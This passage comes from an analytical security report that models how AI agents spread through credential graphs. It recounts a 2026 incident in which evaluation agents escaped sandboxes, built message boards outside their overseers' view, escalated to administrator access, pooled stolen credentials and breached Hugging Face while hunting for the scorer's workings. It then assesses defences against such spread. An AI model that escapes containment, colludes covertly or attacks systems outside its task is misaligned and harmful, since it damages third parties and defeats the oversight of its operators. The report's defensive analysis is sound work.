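A direct test would run one model many times on copies of the same network and change only the number of machines that accept each password. In the earlier example, where each machine holds three credentials and half of thefts and half of logins succeed, cutting that number from five to two would lower the reproduction number from 2 to 0.5. A Monte Carlo simulation of each copy would give the highest success rate that its known connections allow. If the agent did better, it must have found connections missing from the graph. If it did much worse, its skill or token limit would be limiting it, and a stronger model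 might get further with the same credentials.

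## Agent intrusions recorded in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. Unlike AISI's cyber ranges, Hugging Face's network had active defenders and no attack route planted for the agents to find. The fullest accounts are OpenAI's technical report and the investigation by Wijk and colleagues for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations.

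The agents were taking an evaluation called ExploitGym. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must write an attack that uses the flaw to retrieve a secret string, called the flag. Many of the 898 tasks are probably impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 have never been solved by any model.

### A shared credential and a shared server

Each agent worked in its own sandbox with no direct internet access. It could install software from an internal package server, and many workloads shared one credential for it by design. In May, agents in training runs started leaving notes for one another on that server. The shared credential gave them enough access to do this without exploiting a software flaw.

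On 26 June, agents found a flaw that let them turn the shared credential into an administrator's. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server and took it down. Over the next two days OpenAI rebuilt the server and stopped giving new workloads the shared credential. It restarted the evaluations on 7 July.

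The shared credential was therefore gone before the attack on Hugging Face began. Removing it cut one edge in the network, but agents could still connect to the rebuilt server, which remained a junction between them. By the end of 8 July they had a new message board there. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that the board used a part of the server that required no login.

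The rebuild also erased the old messages, but the research model behind most of the attack had trained while the first board was in use. OpenAI thinks improvising such channels in training probably made the idea more obvious to the model later.

### The route into Hugging Face

On 8 July the agents regained internet access through another flaw in the package server. The next day they took over a sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left exposed on the internet, and used it as a base. They did not compromise Modal's own platform. On 10 July one agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, checked that they worked and posted them on the message board for the other agents.

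These accounts let the agents upload datasets, which are processed automatically by Hugging Face production machines called workers. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, the agents used a flaw in this processing to obtain credentials from a worker. By 16:07 they were running their own commands on a worker. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrator-level access in several clusters, groups of machines that an organisation manages together.

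The agents ran code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging service. According to Hugging Face's own timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seem to relate to the evaluation.

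| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing whose model was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation |
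| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) dates the detection only to "earlier this week". Since the company cut off access on Monday 13 July, it probably noticed the intrusion that day or shortly before. The agents had been inside over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

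OpenAI took much longer. Its alert on 19 July came eight days after the agents entered Hugging Face and concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. It then learned, according to Willison, that Hugging Face had already done so because of the intrusion.

### Three classes of edge

The steps on this route fall into three classes. Some used existing connections and permissions, so an authentication graph drawn beforehand would have shown them as edges. Others used credentials that people had exposed elsewhere. The rest relied on flaws that an agent found and the defenders had not known about.

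| Step | Date | Class of edge |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox to package server | From the start | Visible beforehand, to OpenAI |
| Package server to the internet | 8–9 July | Unknown flaw |
| Internet to the Modal customer's sandbox | 9 July | Unknown flaw |
| Sandbox to Hugging Face user accounts | 10 July | Exposed credentials |
| User accounts to production workers | 11 July | Unknown flaws |
| Workers to clusters, cloud accounts and code | 11–13 July | Mostly visible beforehand, to Hugging Face |

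The third step is the hardest to classify. OpenAI says that the application in the customer's sandbox did not require a login, while Willison describes it as insecure, with a weak API key. Either way, the edge was outside both companies' graphs. The agents may not have needed it, since they already had internet access, but OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the sandbox was useful because some direct routes to Hugging Face were blocked and the package server could send only limited kinds of request.

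If OpenAI had estimated in June how likely its agents were to breach Hugging Face, its own authentication graph would have covered one of the six steps. Hugging Face's graph, which OpenAI could not see, would have added the last step. A search for exposed credentials could have added a third step, since agents had already found six public credentials belonging to other Hugging Face users on 26 May. An estimate from known connections would therefore have covered at most half of the route, and realistically only a sixth.

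How finely one divides the route changes these fractions but not the effect of the gaps, because the steps come one after another. A simulation that omits any essential edge gives a breach probability of zero, however accurate its other inputs are.

An analyst could instead guess the probability of each unknown flaw, but the result would depend mostly on those guesses. If each of the three steps that needed an unknown flaw had a 10% chance of being possible, and everything else were certain, the breach probability would be 0.1%. At 50% each, it would be 12.5%.

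The number of agents also matters, and OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands in these experiments. If each of 20,000 agents had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of finding a given flaw, the chance that at least one would find it would be 86%. Copies of one model probably overlook many of the same things, so that figure is too high for a flaw the model tends to miss. But some discoveries were not rare. On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes.

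By June, there was already evidence that the package server was a weak point. Agents had reached the internet through it in May, and a team at OpenAI had noticed some disallowed internet access at the time. Willison (2026) later found that the server's release notes credited OpenAI with reporting eight flaws. A forecaster in June could reasonably have given the agents a good chance of escaping, even though nobody could have named the flaw they would use.

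An authentication graph would have been more useful for the attack on OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents took over the machine running the package server, gained administrator access to its cluster and read 956 stored secrets. They needed software flaws to get started but then, according to Willison, relied partly on service accounts with excessive permissions. A graph that started from a compromised package server could have shown those permissions in June. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the breach of Hugging Face.

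### Where the attack resembled an epidemic

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues counted 53 agents posting within three hours of the first message, and 76 within six. Starting from one agent, the number doubled about every half hour for the first three hours, but over the next three the doubling time rose to almost six hours.

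The 1,200 agents were at most about 6% of those OpenAI launched, even though the pattern looks like an infection running out of hosts. Probably few agents ever looked in the right place. Most of those that did had tasks they could not solve. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

Agents also came across the board while searching the package server, without having to be contacted first. This resembles an outbreak from a contaminated well more than an infection passed from person to person. The number of new cases depends mainly on how many people drink from the well, and much less on how many are already ill. More agents joined when OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July, so the growth curve partly reflects the company's schedule.

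The decision to attack Hugging Face spread more like a contagion: agents read about the attack, joined it and posted results that drew in others. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. About 20% were taking part when an agent confirmed that it could read files from a production worker. The share then rose quickly to over 90%.

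In the experiments with infected files, the chance of encountering an instruction was separate from the chance of adopting it. In this case, encounters were rare and adoption was nearly universal, though not automatic. The agents' written reasoning often acknowledged that Hugging Face was outside their task, and one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out.

The 90% is still a poor estimate of transmissibility for other agents. About 95% of the attackers ran the same research model, and they had similar tasks and the same reason to want information about the evaluation. Many might have joined for that reason whoever suggested it. Wijk and colleagues examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Only 25 mentioned a direct assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. (Tencent's experiment on continuing another agent's plan, which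 the incident prompted, gave models ordinary tasks instead.)

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them but could not identify it. The end of the outbreak had little to do with epidemic dynamics, but someone fitting a curve to the data might wrongly attribute the decline to a shortage of new recruits, or to Hugging Face's defences, which shut out the remaining agents a day later.

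On 19 July, agents running a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had left on OpenAI's package server and used it to regain administrator access. This was something like reinfection, because the key, like the infected files, remained a danger after the agents that left it were gone.

### Pooled credentials and a chosen target

Schneier compares the incident with the Morris worm because both were experiments that escaped from the lab. The comparison is reasonable when the question is legal responsibility, but the two spread differently. The worm copied itself from machine to machine, whereas OpenAI's agents kept running at OpenAI and controlled Hugging Face's workers from outside.

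The agents got into the 41 workers by repeatedly submitting harmful datasets to one processing system, so most of the workers were reached directly from the same source. OpenAI does not describe one worker infecting another. The figure of 41 is therefore not an outbreak size in the epidemic sense. The agents did not need a high reproduction number, because they could use the same entry point as often as they liked.

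The message board made credentials much easier to obtain. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has an independent 0.1% chance of finding a certain credential. Without a board, one agent has it on average. With a board, there is a 63% chance that all 1,000 have it, because only one of them needs to find and post it. A model can represent this by adding the board to the graph as a system that holds every posted credential. But any agent can use a credential that another agent found, without a chain of infections between them. For example, one agent used a production credential from the board to read protected rows from a dataset.

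It is less clear whether pooling let the group reach systems that no single agent could have reached. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the Hugging Face breach to one instance of the research model. Wijk and colleagues say that one agent was the first to access workers' files and another was the first to run commands on a worker. If a single agent could have done both, the board mainly saved time.

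The choice of target fits an epidemic model worst. In credential chaining, an intruder finds a credential and then enters whatever systems it opens, but here an agent chose the target before the credentials were found. At about 08:00 on 9 July, it identified a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might contain useful records of another model's work, and asked on the board for a login. Another agent found the credentials almost 26 hours later. An intruder choosing internet sites at random would have been very unlikely to reach Hugging Face.

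A planner's target depends on what it believes, and these agents were partly wrong. Wijk and colleagues explain that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They did not simply submit it, because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. Much of the attack was therefore a search for ways around a check that OpenAI had not set up. An analyst would have had to predict this mistake to predict the target.

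The agents chose their destination deliberately but explored widely once they arrived, unlike the planner with a narrow goal, who enters two or three systems and stops. Perhaps they did not know where the information they wanted was, or whether it was there. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives Hugging Face's daily counts of their actions, which total 17,613, including 12,699 from 11 to 13 July. If each of those later actions had carried an independent one-in-10,000 chance of detection, the agents would have had only a 28% chance of going unnoticed.

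### What the accounts leave unsettled

Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the tests, and OpenAI describes the motive similarly. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The three investigators' organisations told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*) that the agents already had a way to produce the answers.

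Wijk and colleagues examined the reasoning of 100 agents, of which 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. An AI model assigned these labels, and the investigators did not have time to check them in detail. They add that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, because other agents' records might also show how the scorer behaved.

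The accounts differ on other points:

| Question | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How many exposed Hugging Face credentials did the agent post on 10 July? | 14 | 2 |
| When did the new message board start on 8 July? | 16:01 | About 23:00 |
| Did the agents achieve their aims? | Yes | They found no general way to fool the scorer by 13 July |

The number of credentials makes little difference to whether a route existed, because one working credential was enough. It would matter to a defender who found and revoked only some of them. Both starting times may be right, because the agent that founded the main board spent about seven hours testing whether it could create entries on the server before posting a message, and OpenAI may have dated the board from the first test.

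According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face later clarified that the whole recorded campaign lasted four and a half days. Based on the timestamps, the part inside its production systems lasted less than two and a half days.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. The agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and made several errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had falsified in small tests. The investigators could trace well over 95% of the board's activity to agents in their data, but OpenAI limited their work to the period up to 13 July and withheld some figures, including the exact number of agents it launched. Without that number, nobody outside the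 company can calculate what share of agents found the board.

Forlini points out that OpenAI's report also omits the prompts. Wijk and colleagues say that the instructions clearly restricted agents to the intended flaw. The full wording could still help explain why so many agents ignored that restriction.

### Attackers who use agents to find secrets

The Hugging Face agents were pursuing a test score in a way nobody intended. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes people using agents for deliberate attacks. The attackers used a tool called ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets, the credentials a program uses to prove its identity. Agents then used these secrets to take over the applications and act inside the organisations that had authorised those applications.

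This route runs from an exposed credential through existing permissions, so a company could have mapped it beforehand by searching public code for its own secrets and adding an edge from the internet to each application whose secret it found. How far an intruder could get would then depend on what the application was allowed to do.

Agents increase the risk mainly by searching faster. An exposed secret with a 1% chance of being found each day has about a 10% chance of being found within ten days. If the daily chance is 50%, it will almost certainly be found in that time. A company that takes ten days to notice its mistake would therefore face a much greater risk, even though its authentication graph had not changed.

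Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) fits this interpretation. It names six groups that have used the tool, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet, and describes ARTEX as speeding up work they already did, such as exploring networks and attacking credentials.

### An AI tool on the victim's side

Attackers could also hijack a victim company's internal AI tool that holds credentials for the payment system, and carry out every other step by conventional means. In the graph, the tool would work like the deployment service described earlier.

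An investigator could measure how much the tool mattered by calculating the breach probability with and without its edges. Removing the tool would have changed little if the attackers had another good route to the money, but if every workable route went through the tool, the theft depended on AI even though the other steps were conventional.

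## Which defences reduce an agent's reach

Each defence against credential chaining changes a different quantity in the models. Some lower the average spread across a network, while others protect one target. This difference matters a great deal if the intruder plans a route, and little if the intruder moves at random.

| Defence | What it changes in the models | Evidence for its effect |
|---|---|---|
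| Separate tokens with narrow permissions | Number of systems that each credential opens | Tests on invented office tasks |
| Permissions that end early | Transmissibility | 24 runs with one small language model |
| Protecting the most connected systems | Reproduction number or largest eigenvalue | Mathematics and simulated removals |
| Cutting routes to a target | Breach probability for that target | Artificial Windows networks |
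| Checking what a program can reach | Completeness of the graph | Two applications by one author |
| Limiting how many agents an agent can start | Reproduction number of the agents themselves | Mathematics and simulation |
| Isolating agents from other networks | Edges in the graph | No measured effect |

None of this evidence comes from running the same agent on a real company network with and without the defence.

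### One token or a thousand

Suppose 1,000 agent runs share one token and work on ten databases, 100 runs on each. The token has to open all ten databases, so an agent that goes beyond its task can enter all of them. If each run instead has its own token, which opens only the database that run works on, the agent can enter only one.

The improvement comes entirely from the narrower permissions. If the operator issues 1,000 separate tokens that each open all ten databases, every agent can reach what it could before. Separate tokens still make recovery easier, because the operator can revoke one without stopping the other 999 runs.

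Pooling tokens undoes much of the benefit. If ten misbehaving agents from random runs post their tokens on a message board, each can enter about 6.5 databases on average. With 30 agents, the average is 9.6. The operator can prevent agents from using each other's tokens by tying each token to a cryptographic key that only one sandbox holds, but an agent could still fetch data on another's behalf.

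Few automated systems have permissions this narrow. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs such as building and testing software) had more permissions than they needed. Choosing permissions by hand for every task would be a lot of work, so *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested whether software could do it. The test used 600 written tasks from an invented company with six departments and 15 types of permission, each weighted by risk.

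The weighted total of permissions fell by 27.9% when each department was limited to those its staff might need. Adding a small language model that read each task description and predicted the necessary permissions raised the reduction to 84.4%. But the model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 of the 100 test tasks. The 84.4% includes permissions it removed by mistake, so a system that refused every permission would score 100%.

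Noyan had decided in advance that a usable system should withhold necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and be right about at least 90% of the permissions it grants. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model, withheld necessary permissions in only 11% of tasks at its main setting, but granted more unnecessary ones. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate such systems, and argues for counting wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

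The share of permissions removed is also a poor measure of reach. If the one remaining permission lets an agent read a database full of passwords, the agent may get as far as before. A planner would look for that permission. Permissions are chosen before the agent starts work, so the agent cannot influence the choice during the task. However, an outsider who can alter the task description can influence it.

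A gentler approach is to tell agents how powerful their tools are. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, 6 of 11 agents in one test chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that labelling tools by privilege reduced such choices in every model that made them at a measurable rate, while irrelevant labels did not. The privilege labels help with careless agents, but they would also show an agent seeking more access which tools to try first.

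### Expiry as a form of recovery

A stolen token stops being infectious when it expires, so the formula for transmissibility applies. If an intruder uses stolen tokens at an average rate r and a token stays valid for a time τ after the theft, the chance that they use it before it expires is 1 − e^(−rτ).

| Time left on the token | Intruder who needs 10 hours on average | Agent that needs 1 minute on average |
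|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 24 hours | 91% | Almost 100% |
| 1 hour | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 1 minute | 0.2% | 63% |

Cutting token lifetimes from a day to an hour therefore protects well against the slower intruder but does nothing against the agent. In the earlier network where every system has five edges, the threshold is T = 0.25. If each edge depends on its own token, lifetimes must be under 2.9 hours to keep the slower intruder below the threshold, and under 17 seconds to keep the agent below it.

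A legitimate task may take hours, so operators often let programs renew their tokens. An agent that can renew its token keeps its access for as long as it is allowed to renew, however short each token's lifetime.

The renewal service can also be a weak point, as it was at OpenAI in June 2026. According to OpenAI, an agent used the shared credential to get a refresh token, which a program exchanges for a new access token when the old one expires. The agent submitted the refresh token with a forged administrator's token, and a flaw in the package server made it return a valid administrator's token. In July, other agents recovered the signing key, which let them make administrator tokens whenever they needed them. Shorter token lifetimes would not have stopped any of these agents.

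Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, withdrew an agent's permissions after each step instead of after a set time. In 12 simulated workflows, they counted one unit for every unnecessary permission an agent held during a step. Granting all of a task's permissions at the start gave an average of 26 units. Granting each permission when the agent first needed it reduced the average to 13, and also withdrawing it after that step reduced the average to zero.

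In a simulation, a small model, Qwen2 7B, read, drafted, sent and archived mail. After the agent sent its message, it received a false delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another to an outside address. The second message went out in all nine runs where the agent kept its permission to send, and in none of the three where the permission had ended. The agent completed its ordinary task in every run.

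There were only three runs, but the result follows almost directly from the rules, since an agent without permission to send cannot send. Knowing which permission each step needs is the difficult part, and the researchers supplied that information themselves. An agent that planned ahead could also have leaked something earlier by putting the outside address on the first message, because the permission covered sending in general.

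Revoking a token may not end the access it gave. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an operator who cancels an agent's task, revokes its token and sees its process stop. But the agent had already put a job in another company's queue, and that job still runs. In three of the paper's test runs, the operator only cancelled the task or stopped issuing new permissions, and an action scheduled earlier still went through. It did not go through in two runs where the service that performed the action also enforced the shutdown.

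In epidemic terms, a queued job has its own infectious period. Zhu and Wang's method requires every service to account for outstanding work, and gives an indeterminate result if any cannot. The operator can't simply shut down everything the agent has touched, because other users may have authorised some of the same workers.

### Protecting the hubs

The most connected systems are the obvious ones to protect first. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two ways of removing nodes from a map of the Internet. The main cluster survived the random removal of a large share of nodes, but removing the most connected nodes first broke it up after about 3% were gone. *Least Effort Strategies for Cybersecurity* (2003) reports that a scale-free network can stay connected after losing up to 80% of its nodes at random, a problem Cohen and colleagues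 studied with methods related to percolation. The removals in these studies represent an attack, but a defender of a login network can use the same calculation to break up an intruder's routes.

Protecting credentials at random works badly when the reproduction number R is high. Protecting a random share f of credentials multiplies R by 1 − f, so R falls below one only if f exceeds 1 − 1/R. In the earlier example, where 1% of credentials open 401 machines each and the rest open one, R is about 160 if half of thefts and half of logins succeed. A defender who chose credentials at random would have to protect 99.4% of them. Protecting only the 1% that open many machines would reduce R to zero, because every other credential opens only the machine that holds it.

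*Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a review by Albert and Barabási, points out that removing a node damages a network more than removing an edge, because it also removes all the node's edges. But a defender may need to keep the node. A company can't switch off the server that handles its logins, for example, so it has to remove some of the server's edges instead.

NetShield is an algorithm for choosing which systems to protect. It aims to lower λ₁, the largest eigenvalue, which sets the threshold in the SIS model. Testing every possible set of systems would take too long, so NetShield looks for a set S with a high shield value:

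Sv(S) = Σ 2λ₁uᵢ² − Σ Aᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ

The first sum is over the systems in S, and the second is over all ordered pairs of them. The vector u is the eigenvector for λ₁, scaled so that the squares of its entries add up to 1, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if systems i and j are connected and 0 otherwise. The first sum is larger when the systems in S have well-connected neighbours. The second corrects for links between two protected systems, which the first sum counts twice.

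For a server with 100 clients, λ₁ is 10. Protecting the server has a shield value of 10 and lowers λ₁ by 10, to zero. Protecting one client has a shield value of 0.1 but lowers λ₁ by only 0.05. *Network node immunization* (2026) proves that the shield value is never smaller than the true drop in λ₁, so a high value does not guarantee an equally large drop.

NetShield has nothing to work on in a network where credentials lead only downward, since λ₁ is already zero there.

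### Average spread or one target

A defender who can remove only one edge may have to choose between reducing the average spread and protecting a particular system. Suppose every credential theft succeeds, and an agent on system A can enter a file server, F, and a build server, B. F holds credentials for 20 desktops, and B holds the only credential for the customer database, T.

| Edge removed | Other systems the agent can reach | Planner reaches T | Random explorer reaches T in two moves |
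|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | Yes | 25% of the time |
| A to F | 2 | Yes | Always |
| B to T | 22 | No | Never |

Removing the edge from A to F cuts the agent's reach by more than 90% but leaves the database exposed. It also makes a random explorer four times as likely to reach the database in two moves, because the explorer has nowhere else to go. Removing the edge from B to T hardly changes the agent's reach but makes the database safe.

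Protecting a named target is a minimum-cut problem. Each edge has a weight that represents the burden of removing it. The minimum cut is the set of edges with the lowest total weight that includes at least one edge from every path between the start and the target. If all edges have the same weight, the number of edges in the minimum cut equals the largest number of paths between the start and the target that share no edges. Computers can find a minimum cut quickly even in large networks.

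The calculation should include the effort of changing credentials as well as the effort of removing edges. In the office where 100 computers share one administrator password, isolating one computer from another requires either removing 99 edges or changing one password. The graph can represent each credential as two joined nodes, with the edge between them weighted by the effort of changing that credential.

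A complete cut works equally well against a planner and a random explorer, however often they retry. It fails only if the graph is missing a route. But a complete cut may not be practical, because the business may depend on some edges and administrators may not have time to remove all the others.

*Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* studies a defender who can remove at most b edges. If edge e fails with probability f(e), a path's chance of success is the product of 1 − f(e) over its edges. The intruder sees which edges are gone and takes the remaining path most likely to succeed. The defender tries to make that path's chance of success as low as possible. This problem is NP-hard even when all attack paths are short, so there is probably no fast method that solves it for every network.

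The natural shortcut of removing the single most useful edge, then the next, and so on, can miss the best combination of edges. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* gives a small example. An intruder starts on one of three machines, chosen at random. All three lead to one server, which leads through either of two accounts to the domain administrator. The defender can remove two edges. Removing both edges out of the server would stop every attack. But removing only one of them achieves nothing, so the shortcut instead cuts off two of the three starting machines and leaves the third with a route.

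BloodHound's scoring would do better here. According to *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, it scores an edge that leads towards a top-level account by how many nodes can reach the start of that edge. The two edges out of the server would therefore score higher than the three into it.

The difference can be large in bigger networks too. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms* compares the shortcut with the best possible choice on artificial Windows networks, where the intruder can choose among 20 starting points:

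| Computers | Edges removed | Intruder's success, one edge at a time | Intruder's success, best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5 | 52.1% | 48.0% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 49.9% | 26.3% |
| 4,000 | 5 | 37.6% | 37.3% |
| 4,000 | 10 | 37.6% | 11.7% |

In the larger network, increasing the number of removed edges from five to ten did not reduce the intruder's success when the defender chose the edges one at a time, but reduced it by more than two-thirds when the defender chose all ten together. Removing only some of the parallel routes to a target does little good, because the intruder can still use the others.

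These percentages depend on failure rates that the researchers chose, 20% for stealing a credential from a logged-in session and 5% for other edges. The researchers also assumed that the intruder tries only one path. An agent that tried a second path would succeed more often, which is why Goel and colleagues model an intruder who keeps going until it is detected or no edges remain.

Finding the best ten edges to remove took a fraction of a second, but removing them takes longer. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms* gives the example of an hour per edge to check what depends on it, report the change and make it. Administrators may also refuse to remove some edges. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models* describes work that predicts which removals they would accept, so that the plan doesn't rely on ones they would refuse.

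Tyagi and Murugesan report that removing remote-login connections reduces their measures of spread the most. The advice is sensible, but the result is weak evidence for it, because they had already assigned those connections the highest probabilities.

### Checking what an agent can reach

A minimum cut is useful only if the graph contains the routes that matter. Takashita, an independent author, compared two ways of finding such routes in the code of a trading application with an AI component. The application's existing test searched one file for forbidden names, including "place_order". That name appeared nowhere in the code, and the functions that placed and sold orders had names that were not on the list.

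Takashita wrote a checker that starts wherever outside input enters the program and follows the function calls to find which dangerous functions they can reach. Takashita then planted eight holes in a copy of the code. In one, the AI component reached the order function through a helper function it already used. The checker caught all eight, and the text search caught two.

The same person built the checker and planted the holes, so this is weak evidence about holes someone else might leave. A second application, also by Takashita, was a harder test. The checker first reported three entry points that led to dangerous functions, but there were 11. It had not followed one common way of passing messages between parts of the program and had not recognised some module names. Takashita fixed both problems in an afternoon.

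A check of this kind covers every route in its graph, so a planner gains nothing by choosing an unusual one. It still misses routes that aren't in the graph, including those through unknown software flaws. Someone also has to write down what each part of the program may do. In the trading application, doing this revealed a monitoring component that bought shares on a practice account without approval, although according to the documentation the AI never did so.

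### Limiting new agents

If each agent requests b copies of itself, the population can keep growing only when the operator's approval rate, q, exceeds 1/b. Below that threshold, the total number of agents started, including the first, averages 1/(1 − bq).

With eight requests per agent, the threshold approval rate is 12.5%. In Takashita's simulations, no population reached 100,000 agents at an approval rate of about 11%, but 21% of populations did at about 14%. An operator could therefore refuse about 86% of requests and still lose control.

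A planner makes this worse because it can choose b, the number of requests it makes. If refusals have no consequences, an agent facing an approval rate of 10% can make 20 requests and expect two copies. A limit on the total number of agents works however many requests they make. Takashita found that a limit of 4,096 always kept the population below 100,000, which must be true because 4,096 is less than 100,000. But 4,096 is almost six times the number of agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face, so the limit has to be based on how much harm that many agents could do. A low limit also prevents legitimate work that needs many agents.

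### What OpenAI changed

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI mainly limited connections. It removed the package server from the research environment where the agents ran. High-risk workloads can no longer connect to the internet, either directly or through another service, except one that provides cached pages to workflows that need them. They must also run in virtual machines, behind one set of network controls at the sandbox and a separate set around the whole cluster.

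The separation matters because layers that share software can fail together. If each layer has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that agents can find, and the flaws are independent, there is a 1% chance that both layers fail. If both run the same software and share its flaws, the chance is 10%. Planning helps an agent find a service that the designers forgot, although it doesn't help the agent cross a connection that has been removed. OpenAI is therefore also using its own models to look for remaining routes.

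OpenAI's report doesn't measure the effect of these network changes, but it gives a preliminary figure for a different defence. Using the instructions and software from Codex, OpenAI's coding product, could reduce the agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task to less than 1% of its earlier level. This makes an agent less likely to try to break out, but doesn't limit how far it could get if it tried. If the same reduction applied to the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, up to seven would remain, and one is enough to find a credential and post it for others.

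### Separate identities for agents

Narrow tokens and quick revocation both require a way to tell one agent from another. CoSAI, an open coalition on AI security, is developing a standard that would link the person or organisation an agent represents, the authority it has received, and the particular copy of the agent that is acting. With that information, a service could refuse one misbehaving copy and continue to serve the rest.

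In June 2026, a working group of the OpenID Foundation (2026) adopted two drafts on authorisation. One covers how to handle an agent's request for an action that first needs approval or consent. The other covers permission to use tools through the Model Context Protocol. Approval checks each step separately, so a planner may be able to get past it by splitting a harmful action into requests that each look reasonable. Each request also takes up the time of whoever has to answer it.

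The US standards institute is at an earlier stage. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues, published in February, received over 600 formal responses. In a November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) said the project to demonstrate agent identity and authorisation in practice was still planned.
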